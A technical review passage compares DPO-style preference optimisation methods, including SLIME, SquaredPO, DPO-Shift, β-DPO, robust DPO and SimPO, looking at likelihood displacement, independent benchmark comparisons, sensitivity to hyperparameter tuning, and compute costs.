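| Model | MT-Bench: DPO | SimPO | SLIME | Arena-Hard: DPO | SimPO | SLIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.92 | 4.22 | 5.49 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3 4B | 5.30 | 5.72 | 5.93 | 39.0 | 25.8 | 39.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 5.15 | 5.03 | 6.15 | 11.8 | 0.7 | 13.1 |

SLIME led on MT-Bench, but its differences from DPO on Arena-Hard were within the margin of error, and DPO scored higher on Llama. The SLIME paper attributes SimPO's collapse on Gemma to its lack of protection for winning responses. However, SimPO was run at only one setting, with γ = 0.2, which is below the range Meng and colleagues recommend, so poor tuning may have contributed.

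Removing the supervised term from SLIME lowered the Gemma model's MT-Bench score from 6.15 to 5.21, close to DPO's. Removing the floor lowered it to 5.74, but this effect is less convincing because moderate changes to the exponent in the floor term produced scores from 5.66 to 5.86, a range that includes 5.74. The supervised term therefore seems to account for most of SLIME's benefit.

### Changing the divergence: SquaredPO

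The KL penalty in the original objective belongs to a family called f-divergences, which average a function f(t) of the ratio t = π(y)/π₀(y) over the reference model's responses. For KL, f(t) = t · log t. With another suitable f, the derivation of DPO leads to

loss = −log σ(β · f′(t⁺) − β · f′(t⁻))

where t⁺ and t⁻ are the ratios for the winning and losing responses, and f′ is the derivative of f.

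*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* proves that the same loss also corresponds to a second objective, in which the penalty covers only responses in the dataset. Suppose that, for some prompt, a response outside the dataset has a reward at least as high as that of any response in it. If f is smallest at a ratio c of 1 or less, every optimal solution to the second objective gives each response in the dataset at most c times its reference probability. For KL, c is 1/e, so even the winning response loses at least 63% of its reference probability.

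The paper calls f displacement-resistant if its minimum is at t = 1 or above. Meeting this condition removes one theoretical reason for displacement, but the paper proves only that the condition is necessary, not sufficient.

Its proposed method, SquaredPO, uses f(t) = (log t)²/2, which has its minimum at t = 1. The loss is

−log σ(β · ρ(y⁺) · e^(−ρ(y⁺)) − β · ρ(y⁻) · e^(−ρ(y⁻)))

The paper interprets this as DPO with an adaptive β for each response. When a response loses probability, its β rises, which pulls the response back towards the reference model.

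The gradients suggest a different explanation. The gradient of each log-probability has a coefficient proportional to (1 − ρ) · e^(−ρ). At the start, this is 1 for both responses, as in DPO. If ρ later falls to −1 for the winning response and −3 for the losing one, the coefficients are 5.4 and 80. The effective k is then about 15, so SquaredPO pushes the losing response harder, relative to the winning one, than DPO does.

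SquaredPO probably limits displacement by stopping early. If the winning response's probability is unchanged and β = 0.01, as in the experiments, the pair weight falls to 0.12 once the losing response's log-probability has fallen by about 3.9. Under DPO, the log-probability has to fall by 200 to reach the same weight. The same β thus allows far less movement under SquaredPO, and DPO with a larger β might show some of the same stability. SquaredPO also stops raising the winning response's probability once it is e (about 2.7) times its value under the reference model.

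The paper trained Llama 3 8B Instruct on TL;DR and compared each model's summaries with those of the starting model.

| Passes through the data | SquaredPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.8 ± 0.7% | 51.8 ± 1.0% |
| 2 | 50.6 ± 1.1% | 45.0 ± 1.1% |
| 4 | 51.0 ± 0.7% | 34.7 ± 1.3% |

SquaredPO avoided DPO's decline, but it barely improved on the starting model. Winning responses still lost probability on average, though much less than under DPO. Among winning responses whose probability fell during the first pass, 99.6% kept falling in each of the next three passes under DPO, compared with 4.2% under SquaredPO.

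### Which remedies prevent a fall, and at what cost?

None of these methods guarantees that ordinary training never lowers a winning response's probability. Dividing each gradient by its norm comes closest, because a small step on a single pair then raises the winning response's probability unless the two gradients are parallel. Updates from other pairs can still reverse the gain.

BDPO and a supervised term can instead limit the average fall in the winning responses' log-probabilities. If BDPO's average loss over the dataset never exceeds its starting value, the average fall is at most log(1/(1 − λ)), or 0.69 with λ = 0.5. This follows from the single-pair argument because −log σ is convex. With a supervised term summed over tokens, the corresponding limit is 0.69/α, because the DPO part of the loss starts at 0.69 and cannot fall below zero. This limit is 0.69 at α = 1 and 35 at α = 0.02.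 In both cases, the log-probabilities of individual responses can fall much further than the average.

DPO-Shift, AdaDPO, DPO-Positive and SquaredPO offer no comparable limit. Afanasyev and Iov list formal guarantees for SLIME as future work.

How much margin is lost depends on how a method changes the balance between the winning and losing gradients. In the entanglement example, DPO-Shift needs k = 0.67 to raise the winning response by 0.20C, and the gap then grows by 0.50C instead of 0.85C. Strengthening the winning gradient by 40% achieves the same rise, but the gap grows by 0.77C. The difference is mainly because shrinking the losing gradient makes the whole update smaller. With a learning rate high enough to make the DPO-Shift update as large as DPO's, the gap would grow by 0.73C. Some loss of margin is therefore unavoidable in this example, but it can be small.

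### What the losing gradient contributes

Reducing the gradient from the losing response too far lowers MT-Bench scores. With k = 0.5, DPO-Shift scored 0.4 points below DPO with Llama and 0.7 points below with Qwen, although it made the winning responses more likely.

*Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* examines what the losing half of the update does at different stages of training. The researchers trained a model with DPO and recorded its final answers to held-out prompts. They then returned to earlier checkpoints and measured whether the winning and losing halves of the next update would each make those answers more likely. They could measure the halves separately because gradients add.

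For prompts like those in the training data, only the winning half clearly moved a Pythia 2.8B model towards its final answers. For related prompts from a different dataset, the winning half at first moved the model towards its final answers and the losing half moved it away, but these effects reversed later in training. A Qwen3 1.7B model showed a similar change.

These measurements show which updates led to the model's final behaviour, but not whether that behaviour was good. An update towards poor final answers would be harmful. The link to better generalisation is therefore still a hypothesis, although the researchers report improvements in preference alignment, reasoning and tool use when they varied the strength of the updates from losing responses during training.

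The DPO-Shift experiments give little evidence about how that strength should change during training. If the losing gradient is most useful late in training, a k that rises to 1 should work better than one that falls from 1. Yang and colleagues compared three rising schedules with three falling ones on each model. The falling schedule scored higher in four of the six comparisons, and no difference exceeded 0.1 points on MT-Bench's ten-point scale.

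## How the methods compare in tests by other researchers

Most of the reported gains come from the papers that proposed these methods, and researchers usually tune their own method more carefully than the ones they compare it with. Tests by other researchers are fairer, as are studies that give every method the same tuning budget.

### Token weights, β-DPO and robust DPO as baselines

Dutulescu and colleagues compared GAW-PO with seven other methods, using each to train the same OLMo 3 model on the same 209,000 preference pairs. One of these, TIS-DPO, trains one model on the preference labels and another on the reversed labels, then weights each token by the difference between the probabilities the two models assign to it. TI-DPO weights a token by its position and by how strongly the output depends on it. KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad.

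| Method | Average of 11 benchmarks | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.86 | −1.16 |
| DPO | 41.02 | – |
| TIS-DPO | 41.34 | +0.32 |
| TI-DPO | 40.91 | −0.11 |
| IPO | 40.66 | −0.36 |
| SimPO | 40.63 | −0.39 |
| AAO | 40.52 | −0.50 |
| KTO | 40.29 | −0.73 |

Only TIS-DPO scored above standard DPO. The variation over three runs implies a standard error of about 0.2 for the difference between two averages, if the benchmark scores vary independently. TIS-DPO's lead is therefore small enough that it could be due to chance, but AAO's deficit is probably too large for chance to explain.

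AAO had beaten DPO in its own paper, where judge models compared chat responses. But Dutulescu and colleagues fixed AAO's two thresholds instead of training the small network that sets them. Their version therefore lacks the network's extra loss term, which may be a source of the original gains. They also ran TI-DPO without one of its loss terms. They took most of the other settings from the original papers instead of searching for the best values on this model. The model did not learn with SimPO at the recommended learning rate, so they doubled the rate.

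The comparison in *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins* includes β-DPO and robust DPO:

| Method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Arena-Hard: Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 46.8% | 22.5% | 32.7% | 17.1% |
| Robust DPO | 47.8% | 23.7% | 34.4% | 16.3% |
| β-DPO | 48.2% | 23.3% | 36.4% | 17.5% |
| SimPO | 54.3% | 29.3% | 31.5% | 20.7% |

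On AlpacaEval 2, robust DPO and β-DPO beat standard DPO by 0.8 to 1.4 points, which is no more than the standard error of a single score. Across all eight comparisons of these two methods with DPO, only β-DPO's 3.7-point difference on Arena-Hard with Llama is larger than two standard errors.

The β-DPO result is not fully independent, because Junkang Wu, the first author of *β-DPO*, also worked on *γ-PO*. *γ-PO* mislabels conservative DPO's formula, so its robust DPO scores could come from either the robust or the conservative loss.

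*LSC-DPO* (2026) tested β-DPO on the HH dialogues and found that its training signal fluctuated more than standard DPO's. The paper's own method, which regulates that signal, beat both β-DPO and ε-DPO.

### Noise corrections and WPO

PLC-DPO has the clearest support from outside its original paper. In the RW-DPO experiments, Luo and colleagues ran it with its authors' preset settings. With 30% of the labels flipped, it beat standard DPO by far more than the variation between seeds. But they also reused the original evaluation code, so any bias in the evaluation would affect both tests.

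Their simulations compare the corrections more fairly because they tuned every method on the same clean validation data. The table gives the estimation error relative to the size of the true parameters. The results with flips are averages over flip rates from 10% to 40%.

| Method | Random flips | Flips tied to an irrelevant feature |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.632 | 0.666 |
| Robust DPO | 0.406 | 0.556 |
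| PLC-DPO | 0.394 | 0.536 |
| RW-DPO | 0.381 | 0.526 |

Most of the improvement came from using any correction, and which correction was used mattered much less. But correcting for label noise can increase error when there is no noise. With no flipped labels, robust DPO's error was 0.445, compared with 0.162 for DPO and 0.178 for RW-DPO.

WPO did poorly in the speech experiments of Vu and colleagues. They also tested APO-zero and NCA, two losses that act on each response separately instead of only on the gap between them. The table gives the percentage of words that a speech recogniser got wrong.

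| Method | β = 0.1 | β = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 4.6% | 29.8% |
| WPO | 4.8% | 25.6% |
| APO-zero | 3.7% | 3.8% |
| NCA | 3.8% | 3.7% |

The error rate before training was 3.9%. WPO's pair weights did little to reduce the collapse at the smaller β, while the two losses with separate terms were stable. The test used one speech model and one source of recordings, so it is only weak evidence about WPO in chat models.

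### Equal tuning for every method

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, compared eight losses, including DPO, IPO, SimPO, APO-zero and NCA. In their main experiments, they searched at least six values of β and four learning rates for each loss. They trained Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and repeated part of the study with Mistral 7B.

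After this tuning, every method performed about the same as DPO or worse, which casts doubt on SimPO's lead of several points in the experiments by Meng and colleagues. Performance depended most on whether a loss compares the two responses with each other, as DPO, IPO and SimPO do, or treats them separately. Treating them separately brought no gain over DPO here, although it was more stable in the speech experiments. The methods differed mainly on tasks of intermediate difficulty.

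Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025) tested 17 algorithms on TL;DR and HH in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, trying a grid of 27 settings for each. DPO and IPO were among the best. However, they collected new preferences while training DPO, so the result may not hold for fixed datasets. DPO's best results on all three tasks came at the lowest learning rate in the grid, so even lower rates might have worked better.

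Their judge was also too unreliable to separate similar methods, because it was right only 70% of the time. If its errors are random, a true 10-point difference in win rate would be measured as 4 points on average, and the standard error with their 200 prompts is about 3.5 points.

Neither study tested methods such as β-DPO, MADPO or AAO, which weight pairs or tokens differently. Li (2026) compared several more variants in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, training a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model with DPO and 19 alternatives on the model's own answers to GSM8K maths problems, with five seeds per method. The table gives GSM8K test accuracy for some of these methods.

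| Variant | Accuracy | Difference from DPO |
|---|---|---|
| DPO-Positive | 53.6 ± 1.8% | +3.9 |
| IPO | 52.4 ± 0.8% | +2.6 |
| Conservative DPO | 50.7 ± 1.9% | +1.0 |
| DPO | 49.8 ± 2.3% | – |
| β-DPO | 45.8 ± 4.3% | −4.0 |
| SimPO | 38.2 ± 2.1% | −11.5 |

No variant was significantly better than DPO after a correction for multiple comparisons, and Li concludes that changes to the loss bring negligible gains. The experiment is too small to support this conclusion. Because DPO's scores vary so much between runs, a variant would need a lead of about six points to pass the corrected threshold. Li states that five seeds are enough to detect a difference of one point, but the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points.

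A software bug also gave 12 of the 20 variants identical final losses for all five seeds, yet the results show variation in accuracy for every variant. It is therefore unclear what that variation measures.

Li also used default settings instead of tuning each variant, and SimPO's were not those recommended in the SimPO paper. With β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, SimPO requires a gap of 5 in average log-probability, so the winning response's tokens must be, on average, about 148 times as probable as the losing one's. With the recommended β of 2 to 2.5, the same γ requires a ratio of only about 1.2 to 1.3. SimPO's 11.5-point deficit is probably due more to this setting than to the method.

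### How much tuning alone can change

Tuning standard DPO can affect results more than replacing it with another method. In *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape*, Mahadik, Golebiowski and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models of five sizes with many combinations of learning rate and β. Among 16 combinations for the 4-billion-parameter model, the best scored 295 Elo points above the worst, enough to win about 84% of comparisons. DPO improved on the starting model by 176 points, though the worst combinations scored below it. They trained each combination only once, but such large gaps are unlikely to be noise.

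β also mattered greatly for GAW-PO, which gained about six times its original lead over DPO when β fell from 0.1 to 0.002.

Settings that work well for one model or dataset often don't work well for another. Mahadik and colleagues compared nine combinations of settings on two preference datasets. For the two largest models, with 8 and 14 billion parameters, the best combination on OLMo 3's preference data was the worst of the nine on UltraFeedback. If a paper's DPO settings come from another project, its DPO baseline may therefore be badly tuned.

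The GAW-PO comparison is a likely example, because its DPO baseline used β = 0.1. Mahadik and colleagues used the unfiltered version of the same preference data and got their best overall results at every model size with β = 0.01, the lowest value they tested. *Olmo 3* used a length-normalised DPO with β = 5, which corresponds to 0.025 for a 200-token response. Its learning rate for the 7B Instruct model was more than 12 times the rate for the 7B Thinking model.

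The learning rate and β need to be tuned together because β also scales the gradient. According to *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026), retuning the learning rate partly compensates for this scaling, and optimisers that rescale each parameter's update often partly hide it. Pair weights create the same problem. Under plain gradient descent, weights that average 0.5 roughly halve the typical update, so researchers who test every method at the same learning rate can mistake the benefit of smaller steps for a benefit of the weights.

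Methods with more settings also have more chances to score well by luck. Suppose nine settings are equally good, and each benchmark score has an independent standard error of 1.5 points. The highest of the nine scores will be about 2.2 points too high on average. The inflation is smaller when the models answer the same prompts, because their errors are correlated. But many of the gains reported on AlpacaEval 2 are below two points.

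Choosing settings by validation loss is a poor way to avoid this problem. When Mahadik and colleagues chose the setting with the lowest validation loss, its benchmark performance was on average only about halfway between that of the worst and best settings.

### What the scores measure

Judge models often rate responses with particular formatting or tone more highly, and length-controlled win rates do not correct for this. Results can also differ between judged benchmarks. In the γ-PO comparison, SimPO beat DPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 with Llama 3 but scored 1.2 points lower on Arena-Hard.

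Using a second judge helps only partly. Mahadik and colleagues compared how a Qwen judge and a Gemma judge ranked nine settings. The rank correlation was at least 0.90 for models with 1.7 billion or more parameters, but −0.27 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model. They note that agreement does not rule out biases that both judges share.

Benchmarks with fixed answers depend less on judges, but they measure different abilities. The average rank correlation between pairs of them ranged from −0.10 to 0.27 across the five model sizes, compared with 0.47 to 0.84 for chat benchmarks. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the best learning rate for fixed-answer benchmarks was five times the best rate for chat. A method can therefore appear better or worse than DPO depending on which benchmarks the researchers used to choose the settings.

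Maths scores can reflect how answers are formatted. Li tested 7-billion-parameter models on GSM8K and found that SimPO scored 85.8% and supervised fine-tuning 76.4% when answers had to follow a strict format. With more flexible answer extraction, the scores were about 80.9% and 80.3%, so almost all of SimPO's 9.4-point lead came from formatting.

Dutulescu and colleagues cite falling probabilities of winning responses (likelihood displacement) as a motivation for GAW-PO. But they report only benchmark scores for the eight methods, so their comparison also can't show which methods prevented the fall.

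Vu and colleagues measured both and often got conflicting results. The table covers two speech models, CosyVoice and GPT-SoVITS. Its second column shows the change in the preferred recordings' average log-probability per token. In the staged version of DPO, the model was first trained on recordings that it had partly completed itself.

| Model and training | Change in log-probability | Word errors before training | Word errors after training |
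|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice, DPO on real speech | −0.348 | 4.3% | 6.3% |
| CosyVoice, DPO on synthetic speech | −0.318 | 4.3% | 2.6% |
| GPT-SoVITS, staged DPO on real speech | +0.102 | 4.3% | 4.9% |

Log-probability fell by similar amounts in the first two rows, but speech became harder to understand in one and easier in the other. In the third row, the recordings became more likely, but errors increased. Log-probabilities can reveal displacement, but judging whether it did any harm requires task scores.

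### What the methods cost

Many of the methods add little computation to a training run, but most add settings that need tuning.

| Method | Extra computation or data | Settings besides β and the learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| IPO | None | None |
| SimPO | None, and no reference model | γ |
| Robust DPO | None | Flip rate |
| β-DPO | Almost none | Strength k, share of pairs kept |
| γ-SimPO | 0.5% more training time | Average target, strength of the KL penalty |
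| RW-DPO | Almost none, but it needed two passes to work well | Cut, saturation level |
| DPO-PoP | Comparisons between preference pairs, 24% more training time | Maximum target, update speed of the model copy |
| MADPO | A separate reward model | c_min, c_max, λ, τ |
| SP²DPO | Nine ratings per pair | Lowest and highest β |
| TIS-DPO | Two additional models trained with DPO | Several, including limits on the token weights |
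| GAW-PO | 63 GPU-hours for the weights, against 40 for a training run | Size of the probe |

If TIS-DPO's two additional models each take as long to train as an ordinary run, they would add about 80 GPU-hours to the OLMo 3 experiment, more than GAW-PO's weights would add.

Some methods add a parameter in the hope of making the others easier to choose. For example, according to *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026), α-DPO adds one that moves the loss between SimPO and DPO, to make it less sensitive to β and γ.

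Searching for good settings can take far more compute than calculating the weights. At 40 GPU-hours per run, trying six values of β with each of four learning rates takes 960 GPU-hours. Adding another setting with three possible values raises the total to 2,880. Evaluation also takes compute, and accounted for 3,395 of the 11,849 GPU-hours that Mahadik and colleagues used.

Short runs can reduce the compute needed to choose settings. In the main experiments by Mahadik and colleagues, the ranking of settings after about 30% of training had a correlation of 0.63 to 0.90 with the final ranking, depending on model size. Running all 24 combinations for 30% of training and finishing only the best four would take about 400 GPU-hours instead of 960, though it could miss the best setting. The 560 GPU-hours saved would be almost nine times the amount needed to compute GAW-PO's weights.
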